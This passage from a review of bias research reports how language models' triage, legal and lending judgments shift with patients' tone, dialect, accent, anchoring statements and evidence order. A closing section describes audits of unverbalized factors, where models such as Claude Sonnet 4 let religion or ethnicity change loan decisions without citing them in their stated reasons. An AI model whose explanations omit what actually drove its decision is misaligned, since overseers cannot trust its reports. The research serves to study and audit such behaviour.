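| Qwen2.5 32B | −12 | −16 | −15 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14 | −13 | −13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o lost about 10 points when messages had a colourful tone, twice as many as the physicians lost. On the same messages, Llama and DeepSeek lost about as much when GPT-4o changed only the patient's sex as when the tone was colourful. GPT-4o and Qwen lost about 2 to 4 points more from tone than from sex. The study did not test messages that GPT-4o had rephrased without changing the patient's sex or the tone, so some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself.

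MedGemma's small losses are not a sign of robustness, because it scored only 74% on the original cases. DeepSeek scored 78%, and giving the most common answer to every question would have scored about 85%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more robust.

A loss of accuracy does not show whether the models shifted toward more care or less. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. When a rewrite made a patient with stomach pain sound less certain about the symptoms, all five models began to recommend a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. But some rewrites led models to recommend less care. When a cancer patient's "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing" and the patient asked whether this was "likely" a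 side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and a test. The physicians recommended both for either version.

The study found little evidence that the models were less accurate for one sex. MedGemma was significantly worse at judging whether patients originally described as female needed a visit, but it was still worse after GPT-4o changed their stated sex to male. The gap therefore came from the cases rather than the stated sex.

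### Cases where physicians kept their answer

Some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. The accuracy of Qwen and DeepSeek still fell by 13 to 14 points, while the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points.

The comparison favors the physicians because the team selected cases in which the majority of physicians had not changed their answer, so the physicians were bound to appear steady. GPT-4o would have appeared steady if the team had instead kept the cases where it gave the same answer. The subset still shows that the models' losses persist where the rewrite gave most physicians no reason to decide differently.

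This selection removed 9% to 27% of the cases with a change of tone, depending on the question and the rewrite, and 10% to 23% of the cases in which only the patient's sex changed. Different doctors read each version, and doctors often disagree, so much of the difference between their answers probably had nothing to do with tone.

### Typos, capital letters and extra spaces

The same research group had already found that models respond to much more trivial changes. In *The Medium is the Message*, the group tested four models, including GPT-4, on nine rewrites of about 200 patient messages. Besides changing the patient's sex and the tone, they added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in capitals or lower case. They compared the responses to each rewrite with those from a second run of the original message to allow for random variation.

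A colourful tone again had the largest effect, changing the advice on managing at home in 12.9% more cases than a second run did. The figure was 9.8% for an uncertain tone, 7.0% for typos, 6.4% for extra spaces and 5.4% for capitals. Advice on whether to come in changed less, with typos adding 3.1% and extra spaces 0.9%.

When the models advised on whether a patient should come in, the rewrites increased withdrawals of care by 3.8 points on average, but increased changes of all kinds by only 2.8. This suggests a shift towards less care, whereas the 2026 study found more unnecessary care. The two studies used different models and methods. In 2025 the models answered the patient freely and a small model, Llama 3 8B, classified the answers, while in 2026 the models answered yes or no directly. The 2025 team claimed only that the advice was unstable, not that it would reliably shift in a particular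 direction.

The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases. Every rewrite reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether it added exclamation marks, swapped the patient's sex or changed the capitalisation. Similar losses from such different edits suggest that the models are sensitive to altered text in general, or that all the edited versions share a flaw. The results are weak evidence that models respond to a particular kind of patient.

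In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Together, the students provided three readings of each of 800 case versions, and the models answered the same questions. On average, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models.

The team concluded that sex and style affected the models more than the students, but its measure, mutual information, does not support this well. Mutual information captures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another. A model that orders a test for every patient never changes its answer, yet its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in this study almost always recommended tests and almost never recommended managing the patient at home, so they would have scored low no matter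 how consistent they were. The accuracy figures from 2026 are better evidence.

In MedPerturb, the students recommended fewer tests and more management at home when GPT-4 had turned a case into a doctor-patient conversation or a summary of one, while the models' answers barely changed. A model that only prepares a file can therefore change a human decision through the format it uses, perhaps because a summary omits or plays down some details.

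### Whether tone is clinical information

One could object that tone is a relevant cue, because doctors pay attention to how patients describe their symptoms. A "really" bad headache may have a different cause from an ordinary one, and "some difficulty swallowing" sounds milder than "difficulty swallowing". A patient who hedges may also be less sure of the facts. On this view, a model that responds to tone is using evidence that the researchers wrongly dismissed as arbitrary.

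The objection probably holds for some individual reversals. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A physician might have found the milder swallowing problem less worrying and still have wanted to see the patient.

But the objection does not explain the overall results. On the same messages, a colourful tone lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 5 points and a change to the patient's sex lowered it by about 4, so the doctors seem to have found little extra information in the tone. If emphasis signals severity, a more emphatic message should lead to more care, but in the 2025 study a colourful tone made models more likely to switch to advising patients to manage at home. Extra spaces have no medical meaning, although a sudden change in someone's spelling might occasionally have some.

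Tone can be informative on average, but people express the same pain in different ways. The 2025 study used uncertain and colourful language partly because earlier research had associated both with women's writing. A model that responds to these styles could treat women and men differently even when the text doesn't mention sex.

Patients cannot easily protect themselves by choosing their words carefully. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) recommends hedged language when using GPT-4o, because confidently worded opinions can mislead it. But hedging lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 9 points in the 2026 test.

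### Dialect as a sign of race or status

Dialect is a better indicator of a person's background than tone is, but a worse indicator of their health. Valentin Hofmann, Sharese King and colleagues made dialect a major subject of bias research with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave models text in African American English or Standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer, without mentioning race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death.

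When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the models' descriptions were much more positive. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human feedback had curbed the models' overt racism but did nothing to remove their bias against the dialect. Those models are now several generations old, and the trials were far simpler than real ones. The study still matters because it showed that a model that passes a bias test with explicit labels can still fail one that uses dialect.

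Hofmann's comparison left open whether the models were responding to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that addresses this. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige but both suggest a Black speaker, so comparing them helps separate the effect of prestige from that of race.

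Ten open models rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing more than half a million scores. The researchers measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with words such as "reliable" and "shady", and found that the stereotypes differed by dialect. These associations could affect tenant screening, but they are not decisions to accept or reject a tenant.

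Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing. But a model may treat dialect text differently merely because its training data contained little of it. A German study tested this explanation by comparing regional dialects with Standard German containing artificial errors. According to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the bias against dialects persisted, so unusual spelling alone cannot explain it. The bias was stronger in larger models and when the prompt stated that the person wrote in dialect. DW reports that models described dialect speakers as uneducated, as farm workers and as needing anger management.

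### Misunderstanding without a stereotype

A model can also serve dialect speakers worse because it interprets their writing less accurately. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in several English dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three grammatical features explained most of the loss in several dialects: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". A model that misreads such a sentence could get a symptom wrong without stereotyping the writer. Better training on dialects might fix the misreading, but would not necessarily remove a stereotype.

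*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typos made the gap worse. Testing dialect and typos separately will miss this combined effect.

Newer models still favour the standard language. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested six medium to large models. The models favoured continuing a text in Standard American English even when all the preceding text was in African American English. When a model summarises a patient's or defendant's words, such a "correction" can change their meaning. For example, "he be working" describes a habit in African American English, so changing it to "he is working" would alter a statement about someone's employment.

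Part of the preference may come from the second stage of training, when developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* shows that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream white English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect. Its judgments of people who use the dialect might not become harsher, so this result explains the corrections better than the death sentences.

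### Accents in spoken questions

Models that process speech directly receive the speaker's accent as well as the words. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much these models' answers vary between accents. In a check with 24 speakers, answers varied most when the models gave advice (average score 8.25) and least when they reviewed candidates (1.97). Models that responded strongly to accent in the main test tended to do so in this check too, although the accents and sentences were different. The score reflects any difference in the answers, so a high score does not mean that one group received worse advice.

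*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examines the quality of the answers and finds smaller effects. The model LFM2-Audio gave the most helpful answers to Southern British speakers and the least helpful to Eastern European speakers, with a gap of 0.59 points between their average helpfulness scores. In Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap was 0.14 points. When a language model instead picked the best and worst answers from each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The answers were about equally polite to everyone, so a user would have little reason to suspect a problem.

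### Advice after a real conversation

Most tests of tone and dialect use altered text written by researchers or models. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead used real people's writing. It added the same questions to the end of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, then recorded the answers of two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A doctor confirmed that the right medical answers did not depend on who was asking.

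In some of these areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. The direction depended on the subject:

- **Medicine:** Both models tended to advise non-white users to seek care more often than white users, although users of mixed ethnicity received this advice less often. Older users also received it less often.
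- **Benefits:** Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for US government benefits, although the rules do not depend on gender.
- **Law:** Llama 3 gave women more favourable answers about their rights than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users, and users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones.

The two models' shifts across groups tended to go in the same direction in medicine (a correlation of 0.68) and in opposite directions in law (−0.52).

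These shifts were small. The largest difference in recommended salary was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, most effects on the logarithm of the odds were around 0.1 or less, and an effect of 0.1 raises a 50% probability to about 52.5%. A test with thousands of conversations can detect shifts of this size on many questions. Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the shifts on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

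The conversations differed in content as well as style. Some users may have stated their age or religion, and many discussed their values or a controversial topic because the people who collected the conversations had asked them to. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about African American English. The experiment measures the effect of everything a chat history discloses about a person. A chatbot that draws on earlier conversations has the same information when someone asks it about a symptom or a benefit.

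## Anchors, evidence order and emotional appeals

People can present the same facts to a model in very different ways. A patient may mention a friend's opinion of the symptoms, a clerk may put the prosecution's evidence after the defence's, and a loan applicant may describe a hard year. These differences in presentation do not depend on the person's race, sex or background.

Psychologists distinguish several effects of this kind. In anchoring, an early or prominent piece of information, such as the friend's opinion, pulls a judgment towards it more than it should as evidence. An order effect occurs when changing the order of the same information changes the judgment. A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality improves the judgment of an unrelated one, as when a witness's prestigious job makes their memory seem more reliable. Emotional framing appeals to sympathy or fear without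 adding any fact that matters under the rules of the decision.

Order effects are the easiest to test cleanly, because the researcher only rearranges the text, so both versions contain the same evidence. Tests of the other effects add or replace words, which may carry some evidence. For instance, a friend who has seen the patient might know something the patient left out.

### A friend's opinion in medical triage

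The Mount Sinai study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. It tested ChatGPT Health on each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which combined the patient's race and sex with a barrier to care, such as a lack of transport, and an anchoring statement, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

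Three physicians set the correct answers. They accepted only one answer in half of the cases (the "clear" cases) and two neighbouring answers in the other half (the "edge" cases). The team tested whether each cue increased under-triage in the more urgent clear cases and whether it changed the advice in edge cases. The table gives all eight results from Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

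| Cue | Under-triage in clear cases, without and with the cue | Odds ratio | Changed advice in edge cases, without and with the cue | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring statement | 17.9%, 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3%, 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7–36.6) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0%, 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1%, 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| Black patient | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6%, 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
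| Woman | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5%, 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |

Only anchoring in edge cases had a statistically significant effect. The advice changed four times as often with an anchor as without one, a difference of 10 percentage points. These overall rates give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a model that compares versions of the same case, and it makes the effect look larger than it is.

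The direction of the effect is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but the anchoring statements also included false alarms, and the test pools the two. Across all the edge cases, with and without anchors, the advice changed 40 times, becoming less urgent in 21 cases and more urgent in 19. The result is therefore a higher flip rate with almost no net shift in urgency. Reassurance may still have lowered the urgency while alarm raised it, but showing this would require separate results for the two kinds of statement. Of the 32 changes with an anchor, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

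Anchors had no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases, where the rate was slightly lower with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that a cue can change the answer in an edge case but is less likely to in a clear case, where the clinical signs are strong. This fits the threshold arithmetic for borderline cases. But the team measured under-triage in clear cases and any change of advice in edge cases, so the two results are not directly comparable.

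The null results for race, sex and barriers to care are too imprecise to be reassuring. For race, the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage of Black patients to 14 points more. When the diabetic emergency case included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared "Black" with no label.

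Normal laboratory results had a more striking effect in one of the scenarios about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the case contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests are no evidence that such a patient is safe. The banner was also unreliable in five more scenarios that the team wrote, but test results did not consistently suppress it. In one of them, adding test results raised the number of banners from 7 to 16, and in most the banner never appeared.

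### The 52% figure and its critics

News reports focused on a different finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses, it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

In a later test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two tests lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate in real emergencies, because each depends on which conditions the team chose to test.

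ChatGPT Health's explanations in the asthma case suggest that reassuring details may have acted as anchors. They described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the tool handled textbook emergencies correctly but struggled when timing mattered, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

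OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while in the test it had to give a single recommendation after a single message. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people had access to the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 40 million daily users, which probably counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

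Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the 60 original cases, without anchors or barriers, to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases (the two scenarios, each in two versions).

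| Message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as under-triage fell into the 24–48 hour category. Many of these advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' scoring method had no category for such conditional advice, which a patient could follow up with another message.

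This supports OpenAI's point about conversations, but it does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because a different model might have given worse advice in any format. The critique of the asthma case weakens the headline figure more. A physician who checked a sample of the answers did not think the patient had to go to an emergency department. Without the asthma case, the original under-triage rate falls to 5 of 32 responses, or 16%.

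Fraile Navarro's team also tested two models on symptom-only descriptions of all 16 versions of the asthma and diabetic cases. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 asthma responses and 9 of 16 diabetic ones, and its answers varied most when an anchor was present. The test was small, but it suggests that an anchor can affect some models even in cases that Ramaswamy's team classed as clear.

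Under-triage also differs between newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about respiratory illness, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

### The first complaint in a triage conversation

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six models did little to correct a misleading start, though a conversation should give them the chance to do so. The chief complaint is the patient's main reason for coming to hospital, and it usually emerges in the first few exchanges with the triage nurse.

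Real triage conversations are private, so Srirag and colleagues used a language model to write 425 conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The models rated each patient on the five-level Emergency Severity Index at five points in the conversation, starting after the first four turns. The team scored the ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

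Given a complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did much worse on conversations, and their scores barely improved as they read more. To find out which parts mattered, the team deleted or moved turns. Removing the opening exchanges changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first rating, and the change persisted afterwards. Removing later exchanges made almost no difference.

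Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint, but one of their tests suggests that the complaint's content matters more than its position. When they moved the opening exchanges to the end, agreement returned to its usual level once the models had read them. If the complaint had influence because it came first, moving it should have weakened that influence. Shuffling all the turns did change the scores, so order may still have some effect.

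The chief complaint is often the best single piece of evidence about a patient, but the models gave too little weight to what came after it. A patient who first complains of tiredness and mentions chest pressure five minutes later could receive a rating based mostly on the tiredness.

The models did not simply miss the later evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation, and even the weakest model could usually infer the complaint from it. The difficulty seems to arise when a model turns this evidence into a rating. For the four models that gave access to their probabilities, the team calculated the surprisal of the correct level:

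surprisal = −ln(probability of the correct level)

Average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first rating and the last, which means the probability a model assigned to the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six as it read more of the conversation.

Turning on the models' built-in reasoning, asking them to plan first, and taking the majority vote of five answers all failed to solve the problem. Two of the smaller models improved slightly with one of these methods, but the others did worse.

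Three clinicians also rated 50 of the simulated conversations and could choose when to decide. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model. The gap may differ with real patients, because the simulated conversations came from cases with a known level and may contain clearer hints than real conversations. However, the models had the same hints and did not use them.

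### Evidence order in criminal cases

In criminal cases, models have instead given more weight to what they read last. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used simplified versions of six real Polish cases. Each began with the charges, followed by one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

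The order of the passages should make no difference to this rating. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by a number that expresses its strength:

final odds = initial odds × strength of incriminating evidence × strength of exonerating evidence

The product is the same whichever passage comes first.

Each model gave 720 final ratings. Bessis and colleagues compared them with 715 ratings from an earlier experiment, in which 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people read the same cases. The model or person always gave a rating at the end, and in about half of the trials also gave one after the first passage. The table shows the average final ratings.

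| | Single rating, exonerating evidence last | Single rating, incriminating evidence last | Two ratings, exonerating evidence last | Two ratings, incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

In trials with a single rating, putting the incriminating evidence last raised GPT-4o's average rating by 1.23 points, people's by 0.84 and GPT-5.2's by 0.23. The GPT-5.2 figure is rough because the experiment assigned cases at random, so the mix of cases differed slightly between conditions, and ratings varied far more between cases than between orders. An analysis that adjusted for the case and included the trials with two ratings found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2, though a much smaller one than in GPT-4o.

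The ratings do not show how many verdicts would change. An increase from 4.8 to 5.0 might change none, or it might matter in a case close to the standard of proof. Order effects could also affect a court through summaries. A model that summarises a case file has to put one side's evidence last, and the judge who reads the summary may be as sensitive to order as the people in this experiment.

Asking for an earlier rating affected people and models differently. It strengthened the influence of the last passage on people, whose final ratings fell by 0.54 points when that passage was exonerating and rose by 0.39 when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points respectively. GPT-5.2's hardly changed when the exonerating evidence came last but rose by 0.33 points when the incriminating evidence did.

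Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model might anchor on its own earlier rating, but anchoring alone cannot account for GPT-4o's results. It could explain why the final rating rose when the incriminating passage came first, since the earlier rating was presumably high. But when the exonerating passage came first, the earlier rating was presumably low and should have pulled the final one down. The team proposes asking an unrelated question halfway through to test whether any interruption has the same effect.

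The team also tried three added instructions, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points for GPT-4o, and the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased it by 0.39 points for GPT-5.2. For each model, the other two instructions had no reliable effect. None of the instructions removed the order effect from either model. The team avoided asking for step-by-step reasoning because that would have added intermediate judgments, so the experiment does not show whether such reasoning would help.

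Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 produced almost the same pattern of ratings. Random sampling therefore does not explain the order effect.

### Sympathy for a defendant or borrower

Sympathy influenced models much less than evidence order did, at least in two studies. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no detectable response to sympathy, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and showed no detectable response to precedent. Posner and Saran could not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions.

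Whether this makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on what judges should do. If a judge on appeal should apply the law regardless of who benefits, a sympathetic description is irrelevant and GPT-4o was right to ignore it. Others would say that judges properly use their discretion to soften a rule that gives a harsh result. On that view, ignoring the defendant's circumstances could be a fault, even though it would look like fairness in a bias audit.

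Chun and Elkins's near-zero result for emotional stories is stronger evidence of resistance, because it covers nine scenarios and its confidence interval excludes a net shift of 2 percentage points or more. In one scenario, the mortgage application, the rules require a credit score of 680 and the applicant, who describes housing insecurity, has 672.

Training may have taught models to express sympathy while still refusing the loan, which could explain this result. The result is surprising because one might expect training on human preferences to let a sad story sway a model's decisions.

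### Whether explicit rules explain the difference

The simplest explanation for Chun and Elkins's result is that the rule determined the decision. A model can compare 672 with 680 without weighing the applicant's story, and the rule would make the case too clear for an emotional passage with a modest effect to change the decision. The edge cases in the ChatGPT Health test were not clear, because the physicians accepted two answers and there was no rule for choosing between them. There was no rule for the guilt ratings either, and a ten-point scale can show small shifts that a yes-or-no decision would hide.

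The chief-complaint study complicates this explanation. Srirag and colleagues put the rules of the Emergency Severity Index in the prompt and told the models to follow them exactly, but the models neglected later evidence anyway. Those rules leave much more to judgment than a minimum credit score does, because a model has to decide, for example, whether a situation is "high-risk" and how many kinds of tests and treatment the patient will need. A rule may therefore protect a decision only when the facts it depends on are settled.

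The type of cue probably matters too. GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal but responded strongly to evidence order in the Polish cases. The difference could come from the legal rules in the appeal, or from the model being less susceptible to sympathy than to order. Emotional appeals are recognisable, so developers can train a model to set them aside, but nothing in the text marks the order of evidence as something to disregard.

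Researchers could test this directly by varying the rule and the cue separately. They could give a model the same mortgage file once with the 680 minimum and once with an instruction to use its overall judgment. To each version they could add a hardship story or a relative's confident prediction of approval, or reverse the order of the evidence. If the cues changed decisions only when the minimum was absent, the rule would explain the resistance. If order still changed decisions under the rule, the type of cue would matter too.

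Chun and Elkins's result could mislead lenders whose models also make judgments before applying a rule. For example, a model might have to judge whether a borrower's freelance income is stable before checking that income against a fixed minimum. A hardship story could change that judgment, and the model would then apply the rule correctly to the wrong income figure.

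## Decision factors missing from the stated reasons

Researchers call an input detail an unverbalized factor if it shifts a model's decisions but the model does not cite it in its stated reasoning, the explanation or step-by-step working it writes alongside a decision. For example, a hardship story might distort a model's judgment of a borrower's income. A loan officer who suspected this would probably check the stated reasoning first and might find no mention of the story.

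### Omission without concealment

A factor can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned, even if the model isn't hiding anything. For example, a mention of the applicant's religion might make the model slightly more likely to write "the debt is too high", and the refusal then follows from that sentence, although the written reasoning never refers to religion. Deliberate concealment would require something more, such as a hidden instruction. An experiment that compares only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these cases, and Arcuschin and colleagues do not try to in their automated audit of lending, hiring and university admissions.

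An omitted factor can also be legitimate. A doctor may consider a patient's age without writing it down, and so may a model. And a model can openly cite a factor that should not count. In the team's hiring test, English proficiency raised acceptances by 21.5 percentage points, more than three times the largest unverbalized shift in the audit, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. A search for unverbalized factors leaves out shifts like this one, so it does not measure a model's total bias.

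### An automated search for uncited cues

Most bias studies test cues that the researchers chose in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had language models propose the cues and write the test cases. For loans, they used 2,500 synthetic applications and followed these steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar text and takes three from each. OpenAI's model o3 reads these 30 and proposes details that might sway a biased person. It does not see any answers from the model under test.
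2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the cue and one that weakens or reverses it. A third model rates a sample of the pairs, and the team drops the cue unless at least 75% of them change little else.
3. The model under test decides the original applications. If it cites a cue in more than 30% of its answers, the team drops that cue as openly used.
4. The model decides both versions of 200 applications, then of larger samples. McNemar's test checks whether the flips run mainly in one direction, and the team abandons cues that have almost no chance of reaching significance.
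5. To correct for the number of tests, the team divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of cues tested.
6. For each pair that flipped, a further model reads the reasoning and judges whether it cites the cue as a justification. The cue counts as unverbalized only if the citation rate is 30% or less.

For Google's Gemma 3 12B, 152 proposed cues passed the second step. Its stated reasons routinely included 75 of them. That left 77 to test, so a cue needed a p-value below about 0.0006 to count as significant. Of the 77, 56 were cited too often in the flipped cases and another 17 did not reach significance, leaving four.

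The team dropped résumé length, for example, because of the quality check in the second step. The rewriting model had made résumés longer by adding achievements and responsibilities, so a preference for longer résumés could have reflected a preference for better candidates.

### One sentence about religion

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, saying the applicant's debt was too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that concern. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

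A single pair of contrasting explanations is weak evidence that religion mattered. Claude answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs on the same application might also have described the debt differently. The better evidence is the imbalance among all the flips. The reported shift and p-value imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against.

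These numbers also make the 12.4% citation rate harder to interpret. If random variation produced equal numbers of flips in each direction, religion caused only about 90 of the 350, and Claude would have had no reason to cite it in the others. The overall rate could therefore be about 12% even if Claude cited religion in nearly half of the flips that religion caused.

Claude's response to ethnicity does not have this problem. It approved ethnic minority applicants 6.0 points more often and cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped cases. About four in five flips favoured minority applicants, so Claude cited ethnicity in at most about 3% of the flips that ethnicity caused. In one pair, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the figure exceptionally high for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African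 American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

### Loan results across seven models

The table lists every unverbalized shift in the loan test and gives a range where the audit tested the same trait in more than one way.

| Applicants approved more often | Models and net shifts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.7–2.8, QwQ-32B 2.2, Gemma 3 12B 2.1, Grok 4.1 Fast 2.1, GPT-4.1 1.5–1.7 |
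| Ethnic minorities | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7–6.0, QwQ-32B 2.0–2.2 |
| Minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7 |
| Proficient in English | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal in tone | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 |

A model missing from a row did not necessarily ignore the cue. The other six models are missing from the religion row because they cited religion too often for it to qualify.

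Across lending, hiring and admissions, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 unverbalized shifts in favour of women and 21 in favour of racial, ethnic or religious minorities, with none in the opposite direction. These totals exclude Grok, whose three shifts also favoured women or Black applicants. Several entries test the same trait in the same model with different wording, so the counts overstate the independent evidence. Even so, such consistency across five developers is unlikely to be due to chance. The team suggests overcorrection in safety training as a possible cause, but did not test this.

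The language bias could harm some of the people whom the ethnicity bias favours. Immigrants who make grammatical mistakes would lose approvals from both Gemma models, and neither model showed an unverbalized preference for minority loan applicants that might offset the loss. Gemma 3 12B cited language proficiency in 1% of the cases where its decision flipped.

The result for tone is less certain. In one published pair, the casual applicant for a holiday loan wants to "relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a much-needed holiday so that the family can recharge. The formal version adds a family and a need for rest, and either could make the loan seem more sensible.

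### Planted biases and the 30% cut-off

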